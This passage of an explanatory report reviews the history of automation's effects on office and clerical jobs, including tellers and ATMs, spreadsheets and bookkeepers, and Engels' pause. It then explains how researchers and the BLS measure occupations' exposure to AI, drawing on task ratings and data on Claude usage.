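The exception is medical secretaries, whose number the BLS expects to rise 4% by 2034 because healthcare is growing. Clinics can buy the same scheduling software as law firms, but they have more and more patients to schedule, so demand for the work can grow faster than software reduces the labour it needs.

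The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Computerization’s Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (2022) describes a study in which Marcus Dillender and Eliza Forsythe found that adopting office software modestly increased wages and employment in local labour markets and generally raised the skills office jobs required. This is compatible with a shrinking number of secretaries, because a town can gain jobs overall while one occupation loses them. The finding does not show whether former typists could meet the new requirements.

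New office jobs replaced only a small share of the clerical jobs lost after 2007. The Globe and Mail's *Clerks and Cashiers* reported that the United States had lost almost two million clerical jobs since 2007 and gained 387,000 managers. A severe recession began in late 2007, so technology was not the only cause. There is also no reason to suppose the new managers were mostly former clerks.

### Bank tellers

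The best-known argument against worrying about automation is based on cash machines (ATMs). According to Econlife (2015), the number of ATMs in the United States rose from 60,000 in 1985 to 352,000 in 2002, while the number of bank tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000.

James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, assembled the data from scattered sources, as Conversable Economist (2015) recounts. He argues that cash machines reduced the number of tellers a branch needed, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers. According to his figures, which the investment firm Finch Capital quotes, the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, while the number of urban branches grew by 43%. In *Tellers, toil and technology*, Bessen (2015) presents this as part of a wider pattern in which technology moves workers into new jobs more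 than it replaces them.

These figures imply that the number of tellers in urban branches fell by 7%. A hundred branches with 20 tellers each would employ 2,000 people. After the change, 143 branches with 13 tellers each would employ 1,859. The extra branches made up for about four-fifths of the lost jobs. The national total covers slightly different years and includes small towns, so it could still have risen, but cheaper urban branches alone don't explain why it did.

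Although the number of tellers held steady, there might have been many more without cash machines. According to census counts, the number of tellers grew by 80% in the 1970s. It grew by only 5% between 1985 and 2002, while total American employment grew by more than a quarter. It is hard to say how many more tellers there would have been, because growth had already slowed by the early 1980s, when there were far fewer machines and the economy was in recession.

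Banks also had a reason to open branches that was unrelated to cash machines. Over the same period, states and then Congress relaxed laws that had restricted where banks could operate. Banks might have opened many of the new branches even without the machines, in which case the machines reduced the number of tellers in those branches.

Tellers were also only one group of bank workers. *Where Have All the Tellers Gone?* (1997), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reported that employment in banking had dropped considerably over the previous decade even though the industry had grown strongly. Finch Capital contrasts the American outcome with northern Europe, where it puts the fall in retail bank branches and staff at 30% to 50%. Cheaper branches lead to more branches only if banks think another branch will bring in customers.

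The University of Michigan's Ford School puts the number of American bank tellers at about 600,000 in 2010. By 2025 it had fallen by more than two-fifths, to 339,200, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The timing fits the spread of online banking and then of smartphones. Cash machines had removed only one reason to see a teller, but once customers could pay bills, move money and deposit cheques by phone, many no longer needed to visit a branch. Lowering the cost of running a branch doesn't protect tellers' jobs if fewer customers want to visit.

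People who use the story as reassurance often rely on figures from before this decline. Brookings, a Washington think tank, noted that there were 18% more bank branches in 2017 than in 2000, even though customers could by then deposit cheques by phone. In August 2026 Creators' *What Bank ATMs Teach Us About AI*, a newspaper column, still drew lessons from Bessen's figures on urban branches, which end in 2004.

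A teller who was 30 in 1985 would have been 55 before the number of tellers fell sharply, so the occupation survived cash machines for most of her career. This does not show that an occupation is safe once it has survived one machine. Large numbers of receptionists and secretaries kept working after the personal computer arrived, but software that can hold a conversation takes over different tasks.

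### Bookkeepers and accountants

Before 1979 a spreadsheet was a large sheet of paper, and changing one figure in a budget could take hours of recalculating with a pencil and desk calculator. Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston's VisiCalc put the spreadsheet on a personal computer and updated every total immediately.

According to the radio programme Planet Money, the United States lost 400,000 jobs for bookkeepers and accounting clerks in the 35 years after the spreadsheet's launch, and gained 600,000 for other kinds of accountant. Memex's *So is the spreadsheet an example of job-destroying automation?* reproduces the explanation that accountancy had become cheaper and more powerful, so people wanted more of it. A manager who would never have asked for a budget to be recalculated ten times on paper could now ask what would happen if sales fell or rents went up. Demand for analysis was elastic,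 while demand for basic record-keeping probably was not.

The explanation is plausible but overstates the spreadsheet's role. The number of bookkeepers grew by 68% in the 1960s but only 10% in the 1970s, so growth had slowed sharply before VisiCalc went on sale. Large firms already had computers that processed accounts. Spreadsheets are also used more for calculation and planning than for recording each sale or payment. The Conference Board attributes the decline in recording transactions to systems that combine sales and bookkeeping, which can enter a sale at the till into the accounts without a clerk.

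A net gain of 200,000 jobs over 35 years is also small. There were 1.8 million bookkeepers alone in 1980, and total US employment grew by nearly half over the period. Some of the 600,000 jobs would have appeared without better software, because a bigger economy employs more accountants.

The gains and losses probably went to different people, because an accountant, unlike a clerk, usually needs a bachelor's degree. A clerk with twenty years' experience might have had the knowledge to move up, but national totals can't show how many did. Autor and Thompson found that pay rose among the remaining clerks, but that finding doesn't cover those who left. Some of the other growth was in jobs even less like clerical work. The Globe and Mail reported strong demand for management analysts, operations managers and logisticians, whose work includes finding ways to replace clerical workers.

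More recently, the number of accountants in the United States has also fallen. There were 1.6 million after the pandemic, 340,000 fewer than five years earlier, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology’s Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage*. Employers complained that they could not find enough accountants, so the decline was not simply due to software replacing them.

Software may have contributed in a less direct way. *Technological Investment and Accounting*, by Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter, found that corporate investment in software was associated with slower growth in jobs and pay for people with accounting degrees than for other business graduates, especially those in finance. As the pay gap widened, fewer students chose accounting. Accounting graduates who had also studied technology did better than the rest, and older workers did worse. These associations don't prove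 that software caused the gap. If it did, accountants, who had gained from the spreadsheet, were losing ground to later software, much as tellers did after cash machines.

### What the history of one occupation can show

Feigenbaum and Gross could follow the women displaced by one machine and, because cities adopted it on different dates, separate its effect from everything else. The histories of typists, tellers and bookkeepers rest mostly on national totals, which can reflect a new machine, a recession and a change in the law all in the same decade. Such totals can show, for example, that an occupation can grow for years while machines take over one of its main tasks, but not how often this happens or what the total would have been without the machine.

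Whether computers seem to create clerical work can also depend on the dates chosen. Between 1950 and 1980, as computers entered American offices, the number of clerical workers rose from 6.9 million to 19.1 million, and only seven of the 42 clerical occupations that Hunt and Hunt tracked shrank. But by 2019 the share of American workers in office support had fallen back to its 1950s level, according to NBER.

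People are more likely to retell cases with surprising outcomes, so a collection of famous cases will tend to overrepresent them. Bank tellers became a famous example because their numbers rose when cash machines seemed certain to replace them. The number of telegraph operators fell from about 35,000 in 1950 to under 8,000 in 1980, but few people cite this case, perhaps because the decline is unsurprising.

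Automation created much of the work of keypunch operators, who typed data onto punched cards so that computers could read it. Their numbers rose fivefold between 1950 and 1980, to 382,000. But this new work was also routine, which made it easy to automate. People then began to enter data directly at a screen, and punched cards went out of use. The closest modern occupation, data entry keyer, had about a third as many jobs in 2025 as keypunch operators had in 1980.

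An occupation may also grow for reasons that have little to do with machines. The number of teachers' aides rose from about 6,000 to 207,000 in the same thirty years. Hunt and Hunt attribute this to the demand for teachers and a desire for more cultural diversity in schools.

These histories are also hard to apply to AI because each machine affected a fairly narrow set of tasks. Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge that telephone switching directly affected a smaller share of all jobs than software or AI might. They still consider it a severe test because it eliminated local operators more abruptly than they expected modern technology to eliminate most jobs. But a young woman who could not become an operator in 1930 could learn to type, and offices were hiring typists. Today a receptionist who loses her job to an automated telephone system might apply for work in bookkeeping or data entry, but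 employers can use AI for that work too.

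## How fast earlier transitions were and how many jobs they created

Histories of single occupations don't show how quickly workers across a whole economy can move from one kind of work to another. The evidence on that is cruder and consists mostly of the share of workers in a few broad groups at each census, along with wages and national output where historians can reconstruct them.

The table compares five transitions. The British wage figures come from Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009), and most of the American shares of employment come from *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024). The farm shares are White House figures reported by Quartz (2026), a business news site. Hunt and Hunt counted the clerical workers, and Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the growth in total pay per person.

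| Transition | Start | Duration | Change in the old sector | Where new jobs appeared | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British textile mechanisation | 1770s | About 70 years | Cotton handloom weaving had almost vanished by the late 1840s | Factories, construction, later railways | Average real wage rose 12% in 1780–1840, while output per worker rose 46% |
| US move out of farming | Before 1880 | About a century | 41% of workers in 1900, 4% in 1970 | Factories, transport, offices | Total pay per person grew 2.5% a year in 1947–87, near the end of the move |
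| Rise of US office work | About 1870 | About 110 years | Office work was itself the growing sector | Clerical jobs: 6.9 million in 1950, 19.1 million in 1980 | Mostly middling pay |
| Fall of US manufacturing and other blue-collar work | About 1960 | About 50 years | About 40% of workers in 1960, 20% in 2010 | Professional and managerial jobs, services | Growth in total pay per person slowed to 1.3% a year in 1987–2017 |
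| US computerisation | About 1980 | Over 40 years so far | Secretaries, typists and similar workers: 5.8% of jobs in 1990, 2.2% in 2024 | Professional jobs for graduates, health and personal services for others | Real wages fell for workers in automated jobs |

The start dates are rough, and the rows overlap because office employment grew in the same decades that people left farms. A falling share of employment doesn't necessarily mean fewer jobs. American employment roughly doubled between 1960 and 2010, so blue-collar work, which includes construction and transport as well as manufacturing, could halve as a share and still employ about as many people. Farming's share fell by nine-tenths between 1900 and 1970, far more than workforce growth could offset.

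### Engels' pause

Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain grew almost four times as much as the average real wage (what a worker's pay could buy). Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen calls the first period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who in 1845 described industrialists growing rich while their workers stayed poor. Real wages did not grow at all between 1800 and 1830.

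Allen attributes the lag in wages to a shortage of capital. The new technology let each worker produce more, but only with more machines, buildings and transport. Owners of capital therefore earned more from it. The yearly return rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the middle of the nineteenth, and profits rose from a fifth of national income to more than two-fifths. Workers' share fell from about 60% to about half. In Allen's model only property owners save, so investment could not speed up until income had shifted towards them. By about 1850 they had invested enough for wages to start growing in line with output.

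Investment can restore wages in the task model too, but in Britain this took about half a century.

Population growth made the pause worse, because each new worker needed equipment too. When Allen reran the model with a constant population, wages kept up with output. If he is right, a country with a slow-growing workforce should have a milder pause. But he set some of the model's parameters to match the shift of income from wages to profits, so its close fit to the historical record is weaker evidence for it. Other historians attribute the pause more to bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. If those were the main causes, the pause is poor evidence of how machines affect wages.

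Historians also disagree about the wage data. They calculate real wages by dividing money wages by an estimated cost of living, so the result depends on which prices they use. Allen relies mainly on Charles Feinstein's series. Gregory Clark built another price index and found faster wage growth. He also estimated slower growth in national output, and the two estimates together would make workers the main beneficiaries of the industrial revolution.

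Allen replies that an index using the best price data from both men is much closer to Feinstein's. He also argues that Clark made later growth look too slow by overestimating national income in 1801. Clark used rents on newly let property, which rose faster than average rents during wartime inflation. Allen is not a neutral judge, but he points out that Clark's own index also shows a pause, though a milder one, so the evidence for a pause doesn't depend on whose prices are better. The exact dates are less certain, because the output series rests on estimates for only five years between 1760 and 1860, with the other years interpolated.

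### The handloom weavers

Cotton handloom weavers did much worse than the average British worker. Machines had created their occupation. Mechanical spinning made yarn cheap, and weavers at first benefited (MIT Stone Center, 2026). According to *The labour force* (2011), a history of these weavers, they did not exist as a group before the 1770s and had effectively vanished by the late 1840s.

Edmund Cartwright invented a power loom in 1785, but the number of handloom weavers in east Lancashire kept growing for about forty more years. According to the Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'*, the number peaked in the mid-1820s at around 60,000, or 40% of the area's population. The trade was nearly gone by the late 1840s, when a weaver who had started at twenty in 1825 would have been in his early forties.

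Cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, even as cotton became one of Britain's largest industries, according to Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). Power looms can't explain the early part of this stagnation. In 1807, when few factories had power looms, more than 130,000 people signed a petition for a minimum wage, according to Spartacus Educational's *Handloom Weavers*. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, suggests that the weavers' low pay delayed the adoption of power looms, because manufacturers had little to save by replacing them. Restrepo's model allows for low wages to delay automation by AI in the same way.

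The economist David Ricardo first believed machinery would be good for workers but changed his mind after seeing what happened to the weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that automation can raise wages only if it comes with new tasks that make workers more productive or with enough extra hiring in related industries.

### Clerical work as a replacement job

Office work was one of the largest sources of new jobs while Americans were leaving farms. In 1870 most businesses were farms, shops or workshops, and the owner could handle the letters and accounts alone or with one or two clerks, usually men. Railways and national manufacturers had thousands of customers and employees, all of whom generated paperwork. The typewriter, on sale from the 1870s, made letters faster to produce. Vertical filing, which spread from the 1890s, made it practical to find one letter among thousands.

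Both inventions reduced the labour needed for each document. Large firms wanted so many more documents that they hired more people anyway, much like the imaginary office whose customers respond strongly to a lower price.

Women took many of these jobs. Typing was a new occupation, so women entering it did not have to replace men, and more girls were finishing high school.

Acemoglu and Restrepo count the new factory and clerical jobs of this era as a strong reinstatement effect. Between 1850 and 1870, as horse-drawn reapers and harvesters replaced manual work, the labour share in American farming fell from 33% to 17%. But total demand for labour rose. Industry was growing and paid a larger share of its income to workers than farming did, and that share rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% in 1890.

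The people who lost farm work were often not the ones who got the office jobs. Quartz writes that displaced farm workers "and their descendants" moved into other sectors. A fifty-year-old farmhand was unlikely to become a typist, but his granddaughter might. A transition that lasts a century can happen largely through young people choosing different work from their parents.

Farming's share of employment fell by an average of 20% to 25% a decade, according to Deming and colleagues. The White House figures imply that it fell by about 19% a decade between 1900 and 1945, then by about 43% a decade until 1970. At the later rate, many farmers and labourers must have left farming in the middle of their working lives.

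### From factories and offices to professional work

Blue-collar work's share of American employment was stable until about 1960, then fell by around 4 percentage points a decade. Most of the fall came while productivity was growing faster in manufacturing than in the rest of the economy, which is consistent with automation being a cause, although import competition also eliminated factory jobs. Professional occupations, which Deming and colleagues define broadly to include managers and teachers, grew from less than 10% of jobs in 1880 to about 45% in 2024. Since 1970, their growth has fully offset the decline of blue-collar work.

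Computerisation moved office jobs in the same direction. Between 2013 and 2023 the United States lost nearly 500,000 secretarial and administrative assistant jobs and gained 4 million management jobs and 3.5 million business and financial jobs, or about fifteen new jobs for each one lost. Some of the new managers are probably office supervisors who were given a manager's title, and most of the new jobs are hard for a former secretary to get. About two-thirds of workers in management and business occupations have a four-year degree, compared with less than a third of those in sales and administrative support.

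Workers without degrees more often moved into low-paid services such as food preparation, cleaning and care. Those jobs grew quickly in the 1990s and 2000s, but growth stalled after 2010. By 2024 only health support, which includes home aides, was clearly above its level of twenty years earlier. A clerk who lost her job in 2020 therefore had fewer openings in services than the many available to one who lost hers in 2005.

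Automation since 1980 has also reduced real wages for the workers it affected, according to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What Can the Early Industrial Revolution Teach Us About Technology and Work*.

### How much of today's work is new

Counting jobs in old and new sectors misses new kinds of work within a sector, such as servicing wind turbines. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this new work from the job titles that Americans give to the census.

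People describe their jobs to the Census Bureau in their own words, and coders look the answers up in an index of about 30,000 titles. When coders keep finding a title that doesn't fit, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the index to find the additions. They threw out rewordings, such as "software applications developer" when "software developer" was already listed.

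The year a title entered the index therefore shows when the job became fairly common, not when somebody first did it. Wilbur and Orville Wright described themselves as aeroplane inventors in the 1910 census, but "airplane designer" entered the index only in 1950. "Conference planner" followed in 1990, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010.

The study estimated that roughly 60% of Americans in 2018 worked in job titles added since 1940. The share was 74% for professionals and 46% for production workers. People often cite the 60% figure to show how reliably economies create jobs, but it depends on the strong assumption that workers in each occupation are spread evenly across its titles. The index doesn't record how many people hold each title, so if 10 of an occupation's 200 titles were new, the study assumed that 5% of its workers held them.

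Two years later, the same team checked the older method against confidential census data in which workers describe their own jobs. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) found that 18.3% of workers in 2011–2023 had job titles added since 1970. The older method would have put the share at about one in three. The direct count deliberately treats doubtful matches as old work, but the gap is large enough to make it uncertain whether most Americans work in jobs that are new since 1940. The older method's error may be smaller for the whole period since 1940, because older titles have had longer to attract workers.

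The direct counts suggest that new work has continued to appear. In 1950, 7.2% of workers held job titles added in the previous two decades, or about 3.6% per decade. The recent figure is about 3.7% per decade. Autor and colleagues warn against reading much into this similarity, because employment in a new title doesn't grow evenly.

Between 1940 and 1980, new job titles appeared across the economy, including many in middle-paid production and clerical work. After 1980, they appeared mainly in highly paid professional jobs and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. New work for college graduates shifted from middle-paid to professional jobs, while new work for people without a college education shifted mostly to personal and health services. In 1950, production and clerical jobs made up more than 40% of the new work done by people with less than four years of college. They now make up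 less than a quarter.

New work also goes disproportionately to the young and the highly educated, even within the same occupation, industry and county. Workers aged 55 to 64 are the least likely to have it, so bookkeeping clerks, who are older than most workers, are badly placed to benefit. New work pays about 2% more on average than similar older work, and almost 5% more for job titles added since 2000. Titles from the 1970s no longer pay a premium, perhaps because the skills have become common.

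### Whether automation creates the new jobs

New job titles could appear because machines free people to do other things, or for unrelated reasons. To distinguish these explanations, Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents since 1920 with descriptions of occupations. They counted a patent as an automation innovation if it resembled the tasks that workers do, such as a 1976 patent for an "automatic mail processing apparatus", which matched the work of mail handlers. They counted it as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation provides, such as a 1999 patent for a method of repairing fingernails, which matched the work of nail technicians.

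Occupations with many augmentation patents gained new titles and grew, while automation patents did not lead to new titles, and occupations with many of them lost employment. The two types often affected the same occupation, so counting inventions without separating them would have hidden the difference. Growing occupations also attract inventors, which could create a false link between patents and job growth. The study addressed this by tracing patents back to breakthroughs about twenty years earlier, and the results held up.

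This counts against the idea that automating a job produces its own replacements. New jobs came from other inventions and from rising demand. They appeared faster in occupations that gained customers as the population's age structure changed, and more slowly in those facing competition from Chinese imports. But the result applies to individual occupations. If automation made letters cheaper and customers spent the savings on restaurant meals, the study wouldn't count a new restaurant job, such as sommelier, as a result of automation.

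Deming and colleagues note that office clerks had high exposure to augmentation patents between 1940 and 1980, while production workers had high exposure to automation patents. This difference helps explain why office work grew for so long.

### Displacement and reinstatement since 1947

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how much automation and new tasks changed the demand for labour each year in the United States.

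| Average per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement effect | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Productivity effect | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Growth in total pay per person | 2.5% | 1.33% |

From 1947 to 1987, new tasks replaced almost exactly as much labour demand as automation removed. Over the next thirty years they replaced only half of what it removed, a shortfall of 0.35% a year that added up to about 10% of labour demand by 2017. In manufacturing, automation displaced about 30% of labour demand over those thirty years.

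Weak productivity growth slowed pay growth more than the shortage of new tasks did. Growth in total pay per person fell by about 1.2 percentage points, and weak productivity growth accounts for nearly three-quarters of that fall. Automation that saved more money would have helped workers as a whole, as the theory of "so-so" technologies predicts.

Nobody can observe these effects directly, so Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred them from changes in each industry's labour share. They counted a fall beyond what changes in wages and the cost of capital could explain as displacement, and a rise beyond it as reinstatement. The estimates can also reflect anything else that shifts income between workers and owners, such as offshoring, weaker wage bargaining and higher profit margins. However, the estimates are consistent with other evidence, since displacement was greater in industries with more robots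 and routine jobs. If an industry automated and created new tasks in the same few years, the estimates capture only the net change, so both effects may be larger than the table suggests.

### The pace of occupational change

Deming and colleagues measured how fast the mix of American jobs has changed since 1880. They sorted occupations into 20 groups and added up the sizes of the changes in each group's share of employment over a decade, whether gains or losses, to get a total they call "churn". Between 2012 and 2022, for example, sales jobs fell from 10.8% to 9.1% of employment and business jobs rose from 4.4% to 5.8%, so these groups added 1.7 and 1.4 points to churn.

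Churn was highest between 1940 and 1970. Farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points in those years, and transport fell from 15% to 8% as cars replaced railways. Churn was lowest on record between 1990 and 2017. *False Alarmism* (2017), from ITIF, a think tank that favours faster innovation, had earlier measured churn from 1850 and also found it at a historic low, at a time when fears of automation were widespread.

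Rapid change did not generally hurt workers. Pay grew strongly and new tasks were plentiful in the decades of high job churn after the war, but neither was true in the calmer decades after 1990. How well displaced workers did probably depended more on which other occupations were hiring than on how fast their old jobs disappeared.

Churn seems to have risen after 2019. Between 2010 and 2019 it was among the lowest since the 1880s, but when Deming and colleagues extended the period to 2022, it was higher than in any period since the 1970s. Part of the increase comes from comparing twelve years with ten, because employment shares have more time to change over a longer period. The pandemic also closed restaurants and shops and moved spending online, and Deming and colleagues could not say whether the pandemic's effects would last.

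Churn also leaves out job changes within an occupational group, such as a typist becoming a medical secretary or a bookkeeper taking a worse-paid job as a receptionist. It doesn't measure the difficulty of moving from a farm to a city either, which may have made the older transitions harder than they look from churn alone.

### Whether AI is faster

Steam and electricity took decades to reach most of their users. Steam-powered machines existed in the early 1800s, but American farmers began threshing with them only in the 1860s. In 1899, twenty years after Edison's light bulb, 3% of homes had electric lighting. Factories had electrified only half their capacity by the early 1920s. Deming and colleagues used cases like these in 2024 to argue that AI's effects on jobs would also take decades.

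Offices can adopt AI without much of that delay because they already have computers and internet connections and don't need rewiring. An executive assistant can set up a note-taking tool herself, whereas AT&T took decades to install its automatic switches.

But a business can use a technology without reorganising work around it. Steam-powered factories had to crowd their machines around a central driveshaft. Electric motors let owners spread the machines out along a production line, but only after they had redesigned the factory. An office that adopts AI may likewise have to change who approves invoices, who is responsible for mistakes and which records the software can access. Surveys of AI use are a poor measure of this reorganisation, because a company where one manager drafts emails with a chatbot and a company that has automated its whole accounts department can both truthfully report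 using AI.

The share of Americans in office and administrative jobs fell by 12% in the decade to 2012 and by 22% in the decade to 2022. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so chatbots can't have caused that acceleration. Evidence that they have since sped up the decline would have to show the share falling faster than 22% a decade, or at least faster than it would have with older software alone.

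Retail is an earlier example, as online retailers were using AI to recommend products and manage stock by the mid-2010s. Retail sales workers fell from 7.5% of American employment in 2013 to 5.7% in 2023, a loss of 850,000 jobs. The number of stockers and order fillers, many of them in online retailers' warehouses, rose by about a million. So enough replacement jobs appeared quickly, though some shop assistants may not have lived near a warehouse or wanted to work in one. AI was only part of the change, since online shopping would have grown without it.

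Quartz wrote in April 2026 that AI was driving a contraction in white-collar employment "without clear precedent". A sustained fall in professional jobs would be new, since their share of employment has grown for well over a century. A very fast decline in clerical jobs alone would have a precedent in the decline of farm jobs after 1945.

If total employment stays constant, the clerical group, which had 16.4 million people in 2025, would lose about 3.6 million jobs over ten years at the rate of the decade to 2022, and about 7 million at farming's postwar rate. About 4.1 million clerical workers are 55 or over, so retirements could cover nearly all of the smaller loss if employers hired few replacements. At the faster rate, some 3 million of the losses would fall on people who were not close to retirement.

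## Which clerical occupations are most exposed to AI

Customer service representatives score high on each of the main American measures of exposure to AI. The ranking of other clerical occupations depends on the measure. Some researchers rate what a language model could do with each task in a job, while others count what people ask AI systems to do or survey workers about their own use of AI. Human raters gave bookkeeping clerks a score close to the average for all occupations. In data from a single AI company, data entry keyers can appear near the top or well below expectations, depending on how researchers process the data.

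### Scoring a secretary's tasks

Many later measures build on a rule from *GPTs are GPTs*, by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked at OpenAI. They asked whether a language model would at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality of the result. The quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. Each task gets one of three ratings:

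- **E1:** a chatbot alone could halve the time.
- **E2:** a chatbot alone could not, but software built around a language model could.
- **E0:** neither could, or the result would be worse.

O*NET lists 19,265 tasks across the economy and marks each one as core or supplemental to its occupation. For the invented school secretary, the ratings might look like this:

| Task | Type | Rating | Reason |
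|---|---|---|---|
| Take a call and record an absence | Core | E2 | Requires speech recognition and access to the database |
| Open and hand out the post | Supplemental | E0 | Physical work |
| Move the head teacher's meeting | Core | E2 | Requires access to four calendars |
| Type up meeting notes | Core | E1 | A chatbot can turn rough notes into minutes |
| Check a teacher's letter | Core | E1 | A chatbot can correct pasted text |
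| Get the photocopier repaired | Supplemental | E0 | Little time to save |
| Add up hours and submit the payroll | Core | E2 | Requires access to timesheets and the payroll system |
| Calm the angry father | Core | E0 | Needs a person at the desk |

Core tasks count twice as much as supplemental ones. The six core tasks are therefore worth 12 points and the two supplemental ones 2, which makes 14 in all. The E1 tasks have 4 of those points and the E2 tasks have 6. Eloundou and colleagues calculate three scores, which differ in how they treat E2:

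- α counts only E1, so it is 4/14, or 29%.
- β adds half of E2, so it is (4 + 3)/14, or 50%.
- ζ adds all of E2, so it is (4 + 6)/14, or 71%.

"GPTs are GPTs" mostly reports β, an exposure measure that gives E2 tasks half weight because a firm has to invest in extra software before it can use AI for them.

A single judgement can change the score considerably. If a rater decided that a chatbot alone could halve the time needed to reschedule the meeting, β would rise from 50% to 57%. O*NET lists thirty tasks for a real secretary, so each rating affects the score less, but raters have more tasks to disagree about.

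Eloundou and colleagues had people rate work activities and some of the tasks, and had GPT-4 rate all the tasks. On α, the human and GPT-4 ratings matched 81% of the time. But only about 15% of tasks were E1, and two raters who each picked 15% of tasks at random would match about 75% of the time. On β, the human and GPT-4 ratings matched 66% of the time. Some of the disagreements were over tasks that existing software can already do, such as making reservations, and tasks for which people expect human judgement or empathy, both of which are common in secretarial work.

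The human raters knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that good ratings require people who do the jobs, or at least know them in depth. Someone who has never worked on a front desk may underestimate how much of a phone call is spent working out what the caller wants.

The ratings are also based on the models of early 2023. Much of the software behind an E2 rating was hypothetical then, but firms can now buy products that read calendars and fill in databases. ζ is therefore probably a better measure than β of what AI can do in a secretary's job today. Some E0 ratings may also be out of date.

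The website Singulariki tabulates β from the human ratings. Customer service representatives score 70%, receptionists 58%, general secretaries 57% and general office clerks 50%, compared with an average of 30% across all occupations. Supervisors of clerical workers score 53%, so promotion to supervisor doesn't make a clerk much less exposed.

Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks score only 31%, which is surprising for work that follows so many explicit rules. This may be because accounting software had already taken over much of the routine work, and the score reflects only how much time a language model would save. If so, a low score does not mean the job is safe, because older or different technologies can still shrink an occupation. The BLS attributes the decline it expects in telephone operators to automated phone systems, and the decline in data entry keyers partly to mobile data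 capture and software that reads printed text, according to TechInformed.

### The official exposure categories

In August 2026 the BLS sorted every occupation for which it makes projections into four categories of exposure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains how it combined five measures from outside researchers:

| Measure | What it compares with jobs | Kind |
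|---|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Survey answers on whether ten uses of AI relate to the abilities a job requires | Theoretical |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Human and GPT-4 ratings of time saved | Theoretical |
| Eisfeldt and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings of time saved | Theoretical |
| Anthropic | Use of its model Claude | Observed |
| Microsoft | Use of its assistant Copilot | Observed |

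The measures use different scales, so the BLS first converted each score into a percentile rank, the share of occupations with a lower score. It then took the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two observed ones. For example, an occupation that ranks above 60%, 80% and 90% of others on the theoretical measures, and above 50% and 70% on the observed ones, would have medians of 80% and 60%. A clustering algorithm then sorted occupations with similar pairs of medians into low, moderate, high and very high exposure groups.

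The top category has 206 of the 831 occupations, according to TechInformed, and includes both customer service representatives and web developers. The BLS expects the number of customer service representatives to fall over the next decade and the number of web developers to rise, which fits its warning that the categories don't forecast employment.

The categories rank occupations against one another, so they don't measure how much AI can do in absolute terms. If AI became twice as useful for every job, no occupation's rank would change. An occupation could also drop a category because AI had improved faster at other work, even if none of its own tasks had become less exposed.

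The five measures provide less evidence than their number suggests, because three of them depend on the same rule. Eisfeldt and colleagues applied Eloundou's rule with a different model, and Anthropic counts a task only if Eloundou rated it as one that AI could speed up. A mistake in that rule, such as not accounting for how much a receptionist's job depends on being there in person, could therefore affect all three.

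The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) lists other limits. The theoretical measures assume AI capabilities from mid-2023 or earlier, and most of the five leave out image and video generation. The observed measures may overrepresent early adopters. None of the categories separates automation from augmentation. All five measures treat the parts of a job as independent, although a secretary may know whether to interrupt her boss only because she has taken the calls all morning. Some measures don't cover every occupation, so the BLS estimated the missing scores, about 5% of the total, from the other measures and the occupation's broad group.

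### What people use Claude for

Observed exposure is exposure measured from what people actually use AI systems for. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, calculated it from the use of Claude, for Anthropic, the company that makes it. The calculation has four steps:

1. Match conversations with Claude, and requests that companies' software sends to it, to O*NET tasks.
2. Count a task as covered if Eloundou's ratings say that AI could speed it up and Claude does enough of it for work.
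3. Give full weight to tasks that Claude does automatically and half weight to tasks where it helps a person.
4. Average the results, weighted by how much of the working day each task takes.

A clerk might spend half her time on a task Claude automates, a quarter on one it helps with and a quarter on tasks it doesn't cover. Her occupation would score 50% + 12.5%, or about 63%.

In Anthropic's ranking of occupations by exposure to AI, computer programmers came first, at 75%, and customer service representatives second. Data entry keyers scored 67% because their main task, reading documents and entering the data, is one people already use Claude to automate. Customer service tasks increasingly appear in requests that companies' software sends to Claude. These requests are stronger evidence of automation than a worker asking a chatbot for help, because the company has usually had to build Claude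 into its own systems first. About 30% of American workers, including cooks and bartenders, have jobs that scored zero.

Anthropic also compares actual use with possible use. It puts the theoretical exposure of office and administrative work at 90%, far above the human β ratings for the main clerical occupations. The two figures may not count the same thing. β gives E2 tasks half weight, so it could average 90% only if a chatbot alone could halve the time on at least 80% of the work. Anthropic describes its figure as the share of tasks that language models could theoretically perform, so it may count E2 tasks in full. Anthropic's figure also weights tasks by time, while the human β scores do not.

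Laws, software and the need for checking can keep people from using AI for tasks it could do. In Eloundou's ratings, for example, authorising drug refills is a task that a language model alone could speed up, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude do it.

They also cite research that reaches different conclusions about how exposure affects employment. One theory is that when a job's tasks depend on one another, employment may not fall until AI has reached all of them. Other work finds that higher average exposure reduces demand for labour, but that the effect can be smaller when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks. Two occupations that both score 50% could therefore fare quite differently.

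### Why the rankings disagree

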